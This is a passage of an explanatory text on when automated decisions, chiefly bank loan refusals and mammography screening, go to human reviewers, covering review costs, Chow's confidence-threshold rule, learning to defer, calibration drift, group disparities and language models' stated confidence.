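Careful review takes time. Suppose a bank flags 400 unexplained refusals a day and an officer needs 12 minutes for each. That is 80 hours of work, so the bank needs ten reviewers who work eight hours a day without breaks. If it has only four, they can spend less than five minutes on each file, or they can take the full 12 minutes and fall behind by 240 files a day. If a second officer checks every decision, which the EDPS suggests for critical cases, the bank needs twenty reviewers.

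More accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a regulator that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to prepare. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the regulator will approve 50% more harmful products than before.

The bank could instead review a refusal only when the applicant asks. It would then have fewer cases and could spend longer on each, and the applicant could point out what was wrong. Let *b* be the share of wrong refusals that officers correct when they review every file. If applicants have to ask, let *a* be the share of wrongly refused applicants who do so, and *s* the share of those whose refusals the officers correct. Review on request corrects more mistakes if

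$$a \times s > b$$

Suppose that 20 of the bank's 400 daily refusals are wrong, and that officers who spend 12 minutes on every file correct 40% of them, or 8. If officers instead reviewed a refusal only when the applicant asked, spending an hour on each request and considering evidence from the applicant, they might correct 80% of the wrong refusals they reviewed. If half of the wrongly refused applicants asked, the officers would again correct 8 refusals. If 5% of the other 380 applicants also asked, there would be 29 requests, which would take 29 hours a day instead of 80.

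Review on request would also give officers fewer chances to overturn correct refusals. If they wrongly overturned 3% of the correct refusals they saw, they would approve about 11 bad loans a day when reviewing every file, but fewer than one when reviewing on request.

If only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, the bank would correct between one and two of the 20 mistakes. The people who don't ask may also be those who most need help, such as applicants who don't know they can ask or who assume the computer must be right. The bank could reach more of them by including in the refusal letter the data it used and a simple way to request a review. Waiting for a request is riskier when an AI output would stop someone's disability payments, because the person may run out of money before anyone looks at the case.

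A bank could also have an officer review a random sample of the refusals that nobody questions. Reviewing 40 files a day, at 12 minutes each, would occupy one officer. The European Union paper warns that sampling often finds mistakes only after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample get no individual review. But sampling could reveal a recurring fault, such as debts attached to the wrong person, which the bank could then correct for everyone. Together, the sample and the reviews on request would take 37 hours a day, less than half the time needed to review every file.

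## Confidence thresholds and referral of uncertain cases

An officer who reviews a random sample of refusals spends most of the day on applications the model got right. A bank can use the officer's time better if the model estimates how likely each of its answers is to be correct. The bank then sets a confidence threshold, a cut-off on that estimate, and refers every case below it to a person. This alternative to requiring human intervention for every unexplained decision refers cases when the model is likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone can explain the output.

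### Chow's rule

The standard way to choose the threshold comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which developed an idea Chow had published in 1957. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and that referring a case to a person costs *d*. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, using it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is cheaper when

$$1-p > d, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1-d$$

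With *d* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with 85% confidence goes to a person, because its expected loss of 0.15 is greater than the referral loss of 0.1. An answer with 95% confidence takes effect automatically.

The bank doesn't need exact probabilities to apply this rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which *d* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. It makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both are above the threshold.

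The cost of referral has to include both the officer's time and the officer's mistakes. In an earlier example, each review cost $25, each mistake cost $1,000 and officers got 9% of the applications wrong. *d* is therefore 0.025 + 0.09 = 0.115, and the threshold is 88.5%. Chow's rule therefore applies the earlier error condition to each application instead of to a whole batch.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the bank needs two cut-offs. Let *p* now be the probability that an applicant will repay, and suppose that a wrong approval costs 1, a wrong refusal costs 0.2 and a referral costs 0.1. The bank should approve automatically when *p* is above 90%, because the expected cost of approving, 1 − *p*, is then less than the cost of a referral. It should refuse automatically when *p* is below 50%, because the expected cost of refusing, 0.2*p*, is then also below 0.1. Officers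 would decide the cases in between.

An applicant with a 45% chance of repaying would therefore be refused without an officer reviewing her file. If the bank also counted the harm to her and set the loss from a wrong refusal at 0.5, it would refuse automatically only below 20%, and an officer would review her file. A bank that considers only its own losses will leave many doubtful refusals to the model.

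### Referring a case only when the person would do better

Chow's rule assumes that every referral costs the same, but an officer may be much better at some applications than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that learns from a particular expert's past decisions. It trains one function to predict the answer and another to choose whether the model or the expert should decide. According to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the ideal version refers case *x* when

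$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{model is right} \mid x)$$

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of Chow's rule. If an officer is right 90% of the time on every kind of application, the threshold is again 0.9.

The two rules refer different applicants when the officers' accuracy varies. Suppose the model is 70% confident about an applicant with an unusual mixture of debts, and officers get only 60% of such cases right. Chow's rule with a 90% threshold would refer her, but the refined version would keep the model's answer. If the model is 92% confident about a self-employed builder, and officers who know the building trade get 97% of such cases right, the refined version would refer him but Chow's rule would not.

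To train such a system, a bank needs its officers' judgements on many cases where it knows the correct answer. It could ask them to assess old loans, but it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The officer's accuracy may also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent performance and refers fewer cases when that performance gets worse. It outperformed ordinary referral methods in tests with simulated experts. However, the system can learn whether the expert was right only on cases it refers, and only after someone has checked the answer. A hospital may have a biopsy result within weeks, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults,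 which is far too late to detect a temporary drop in the officer's accuracy.

### Calibration and the share of cases decided automatically

A 90% confidence threshold is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Such a model is right on 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence.

Suppose a well-calibrated model handles 10,000 applications. It gives 99% confidence to 6,000 of its answers, 96% to 2,000, 88% to 1,000 and 76% to the last 1,000. The bank should expect 60, 80, 120 and 240 mistakes in these groups, or 500 in all. Suppose also that officers get 10% of the referred cases wrong, and ignore the cost of their time. The bank's choice of threshold then has these results:

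| Threshold | Decided automatically | Model's errors | Model's error rate | Officers' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 9,000 | 260 | 2.9% | 100 | 360 |
| 90% | 8,000 | 140 | 1.8% | 200 | 340 |
| 98% | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 400 | 460 |

A higher threshold always makes the automatic decisions more accurate here, but beyond 90% it increases total mistakes, because officers take over cases that the model would have decided better. A bank that reported only the 1.0% error rate in the last row would seem to be doing very well. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly warns that a referral rate cannot show whether a system is acceptable, because it does not measure what happens to the referred cases.

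Suppose that under the rule, the same bank refers 2,000 applications because nobody can explain the model's answers, and those answers are wrong 5% of the time, like the rest. Officers would replace the model's 100 mistakes with 200 of their own, bringing the total to 600. If the bank instead referred the 2,000 least confident answers, the total would be 340. The rule would do as well only if the unexplained answers were wrong 18% of the time, about ten times as often as the explained ones. As described earlier, nobody has shown that a missing explanation predicts error that well.

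The assumption that officers have a constant 10% error rate favours the threshold, because cases that are uncertain for the model may be hard for people too. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. An ambiguous applicant has a record shared by many people who repaid and many who defaulted. An officer who sees only the same record can do little better than guess, although new information about the applicant might resolve the uncertainty. A novel applicant, such as someone who has just arrived from abroad, resembles hardly anyone in the training data. An officer who understands foreign credit records may have an advantage over the model in such a case.

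Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction to tell these cases apart. For each possible answer, the method measures how unusual the applicant would be compared with earlier cases if that answer were true, and discards the answer if she would be too unusual. If exactly one answer is left, the bank can use it. If both "will repay" and "will default" are left, the case is ambiguous, and if neither is left, it is novel.

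The method guarantees that the correct answer is among those left in all but a chosen share *ε* of cases. This is not the error rate of the automatic decisions. When both answers are left, one of them must be right, and when neither is left, the method has certainly failed. All the other failures occur where one answer is left, so the error rate for those cases is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{one answer left}) = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{no answer left})}{P(\text{one answer left})}$$

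If *ε* is 5% and the method always leaves at least one answer, and exactly one in 60% of cases, then 8.3% of the automatic decisions are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had calculated this error rate with incorrect formulas. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling old ones, so it may fail in a recession.

### What breast screening shows about referral

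The best evidence on referral comes from breast screening. Outside the United States, screening programmes generally have two people read each mammogram. Most women screened are healthy, so a system that could identify the clearly normal scans would save a great deal of work.

#### One reader or two in MASAI

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 to help decide how many radiologists would read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial's results don't show the effect of the referral system separately from the effect of this help.

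*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They are a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, since a programme can find more cancers partly by detecting ones that would never have caused harm.

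There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, and the data were consistent with a ratio from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it did so because 1.18 is below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1. AI-supported screening had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of the cancers compared with 73.8% without AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

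*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. But a person still read every scan, so the trial does not show what happens when nobody does.

#### No reader for low-risk scans in AITIC

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes the Spanish AITIC trial of 31,301 women. The trial used the same version of the software as MASAI, but labelled scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with help from the AI.

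The trial had a paired design. It assessed every woman's scan twice, once under the AI strategy and once under the standard strategy, in which two radiologists read the scan without AI. Because the women were the same, any difference in the results must come from the strategies. No woman depended on the AI alone, since radiologists read the low-risk scans under the standard strategy.

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the numbers behind these rates. The two strategies together found 252 cancers:

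| Found by | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both strategies | 174 |
| The AI strategy only | 54 |
| Standard reading only | 24 |

The AI strategy therefore found 30 more cancers overall, but it missed 24 that the radiologists found without AI. The software had scored 11 of these as low risk, so under the AI strategy nobody would have looked at those scans. These 11 amount to about one missed cancer for every 1,800 of the 19,917 scans that the software cleared.

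More women also had to return for further tests, with the recall rate rising by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The AI strategy failed the trial's test of whether recalls stayed within 5% of the standard rate. For every 1,000 women screened, it recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. The extra detections and recalls came mainly from ordinary digital mammography. In tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recall rates stayed about the same, but 9 of the 11 cancers scored as low risk were in tomosynthesis scans.

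The paired design could not compare the two strategies on interval cancers. Once either strategy has found a cancer, doctors can treat it, so nobody learns whether it would have appeared later under the other strategy. Cancers that both strategies missed do not help compare them either.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance in place before a hospital leaves many scans unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

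#### How much depends on the cut-off

Norwegian researchers used 122,969 past examinations to estimate how the choice of cut-off would affect cancer detection. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that two readers working without AI had detected cancer in 0.61% of the examinations. If an AI system had cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 5, the rate would have been 0.60% and radiologists would have read half as many. If it had cleared all but those with the top score, the rate would have dropped to 0.53%, and roughly 100 fewer cancers would have been found.

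#### Using the model's uncertainty

MASAI and AITIC selected scans by cancer risk. A low risk score amounts to high confidence that a scan is normal, but neither trial let the AI recall anyone on its own, however high the score.

A Dutch study from 2025 came closer to a true confidence threshold. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a model that estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the model was certain, its decision to clear or recall the woman stood; otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them.

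The strategy left 61.9% of the scans to radiologists. It would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard reading, with almost no change in recalls. The uncertainty measure identified harder cases, since the model's AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones. For example, the model gave a 67-year-old woman with cancer a probability too low for recall, but the prediction was uncertain, so her scan would have gone to radiologists, who had spotted the cancer at the time.

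An earlier study suggests that referral can work even when the AI is weaker than the radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting an algorithm decide the cases it was certain about and referring the others to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the algorithm alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the average radiologist 87.2%, while the combination reached 89.8%. The combination also had the highest specificity. Dividing the cases may work better than having people review AI advice on every case, as they did in most of the experiments described earlier. However, both this study and the Dutch one used old scans, so they could not show how radiologists would behave if they received only difficult cases.

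Breast screening suits this approach unusually well because many missed cancers appear within a few years. A bank has no similar way to learn which applicants it wrongly refused.

### Confident errors and changed conditions

A threshold cannot catch an error that the model makes with high confidence. The Dutch strategy would have missed one cancer that radiologists had detected in a 52-year-old woman, because the model classified her scan as normal with high certainty. The 11 low-risk cancers in the AITIC trial are further examples.

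*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* studied how the kind of software used in both trials scored past scans. Only about 45% of the interval cancers had received the top score at screening. With MASAI's cut-off, more than half would therefore have had one reader instead of two. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

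The asthma pattern would have been even harder to catch. The asthmatic patients in the records had received intensive care, so the neural network could have been confident and well calibrated in rating their risk as low. A confidence threshold would then have let the network decide the cases that most needed a doctor without referring them to one.

A threshold that works today may also stop working when conditions change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set the cut-off for recalling women, and by 2023 that cut-off was far too sensitive. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.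 After about two weeks, the team reset the cut-offs, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

The AI still ranked scans from least to most suspicious about as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old cut-off no longer separated the same kinds of scans. New equipment can have a similar effect. In older data from the same study, the system would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model from the same manufacturer.

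Staff notice a high recall rate immediately. If the cut-off had moved in the other direction, the AI would have cleared too many scans, and the missed cancers might have taken years to appear. Kelly and colleagues also found that the results varied so much from week to week that changes in accuracy were hard to detect.

A routine software update can change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps its cut-off at 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. This was an improvement, but because referrals can change, an update also calls for fresh validation.

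### Unequal errors among the cases kept

Raising a confidence threshold can make automatic decisions more accurate on average while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of images and text. In one of them, a model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it answered every question, it was 65% accurate on its worst group of questions and 77% accurate on the second-worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

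In a test on photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the model was most confident about some of its worst mistakes. Jones and colleagues explain how this can happen with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

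The problem can also affect groups that already face discrimination. In an income-prediction test, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) measured how often models that withheld uncertain predictions wrongly predicted a low income. The rates for white men and Black women differed by as much as 40 percentage points. If a lender used such a model to decide who earned enough for a loan, its automatic decisions could be accurate on average and still wrongly refuse a much larger share of one group than another.

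Jones and colleagues found that thresholds improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the model to perform about equally well on all groups. That training requires knowing each person's group in the training data, information a bank may not have.

Referral may also be unfair to some groups. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that lenders often have less complete credit records for people from under-represented groups, so a model is more likely to be uncertain about them. A threshold would then send them to an officer more often, and they would wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

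Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer than withholding uncertain predictions, but they do not claim to know whether it improves decisions. Officers might rely on a flagged prediction when they would do better to judge for themselves. They also note that an officer deciding alone cannot predict outcomes any better than the model can.

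Supporters of the rule see referral to a person as a protection, whereas Sargeant and colleagues treat it as a possible disadvantage. Whether it helps the applicant depends largely on what the officer can do. An applicant with a thin credit file may welcome the delay if she can submit her rent receipts, but not if the officer only looks at the same file.

Referral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a system that predicts students' performance and refers about 20% of its predictions. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender group, but it was 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences in the mammography system's accuracy between demographic groups, although some groups included few women with cancer. Equal referral rates do not guarantee equal error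 rates, so an organisation has to measure both the referral rates and the errors among the cases it does not refer.

### Stated confidence in language models

Many credit models calculate a probability for each answer. Companies that use a commercial language model often cannot see its internal probabilities, so they ask it to state its confidence in words or numbers. The model generates this statement just as it generates a written reason, and it can likewise be wrong.

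*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

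This pattern is particularly bad for Chow's rule. Suppose a model's confidence is 92% on a hard application, but it is right in only 83% of such cases. With *d* = 0.1, the bank should refer the application because the 17% chance of error exceeds *d*, but it will use the answer because 92% is above the 90% threshold. If the model is underconfident on easy applications, the bank would send officers files that do not need their attention.

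A bank can correct for steady overconfidence by checking the model's record. If answers with a stated confidence of 97% are right 90% of the time, it can raise the threshold from 90% to 97%. But this correction is unreliable when answers with the same stated confidence are right less often on hard cases than on easy ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an older engineering paper, showed that a single threshold is not the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A bank could use one threshold for approvals and another for refusals, but it cannot easily set one for hard cases if it does not know in advance which cases are hard.

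Confidence matches accuracy much more closely in some models than in others. On the life-expectancy questions, the models designed for reasoning gave an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%. The others gave an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found an even wider range among 15 models. They used 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place at a particular time. They gave each model a Brier score, the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

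$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that answers a question with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among four answers and always stated 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that guesser. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and almost all its confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Newer models may do better, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The test also did not directly measure calibration on loan or medical decisions. A bank would have to measure a model's calibration on the bank's own cases before relying on the model's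 stated confidence, and again after switching models.

### Fewer errors, but no reasons

If a model is well calibrated and the bank keeps checking it, a confidence threshold catches errors better than a rule requiring human intervention whenever a decision cannot be explained, because the threshold sends officers the cases most likely to be wrong. It misses errors the model makes with high confidence. The rule would catch such an error only if the decision also lacked an explanation and the officer noticed the error.

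Applicants can still be refused without a reason when a confidence threshold is in place. Suppose that 1,500 of the 8,000 automatic decisions in the earlier table are refusals, and that these are wrong as often as the approvals. About 26 applicants would be wrongly refused. But if nobody can explain the model, all 1,500 would be refused without a reason, and no officer would have read their files. A more accurate model would make such refusals more common, because more of its decisions would meet the threshold.

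Telling an applicant that the model was 97% confident would not help her much, because she still would not know what to change or whether the model had counted someone else's debt as hers. A low confidence figure might help her contest a refusal, much as disagreement among equally good models would, but a threshold would already have sent her case to an officer.

The same gap causes a smaller problem in hospitals. Kelly and colleagues report that the software for England's breast screening programme required a reason for each recall, and the AI did not provide one. Even a 99% probability would not have counted as a reason. Unlike a refused borrower, a recalled woman goes on to further tests, which can show whether she has cancer and give her doctor something to explain.

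With a confidence threshold, officers may see cases that are easy to explain and miss ones that nobody can explain. If an applicant's income is just below the amount she needs, the model may be very uncertain about her case even though the explanation is clear, and an officer would review it. The model might confidently reject another applicant because of a combination of details nobody can put into words, and that decision would stand without review.

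A bank could let the model approve confident cases automatically but have an officer review every refusal. Sarah Verboom, who worked on the Dutch study, suggested something similar for screening. The AI alone would have made 19% of that strategy's recall decisions, and she thought it might be more acceptable for radiologists to check those as well, since most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their scan. For a bank, this would add 1,500 confident refusals to the 2,000 uncertain cases, which would take another 300 hours at 12 minutes each. Applicants would have someone to ask for reasons, but by the earlier figures, officers who decided the added cases afresh would get about 150 wrong, compared with 26 for the model.
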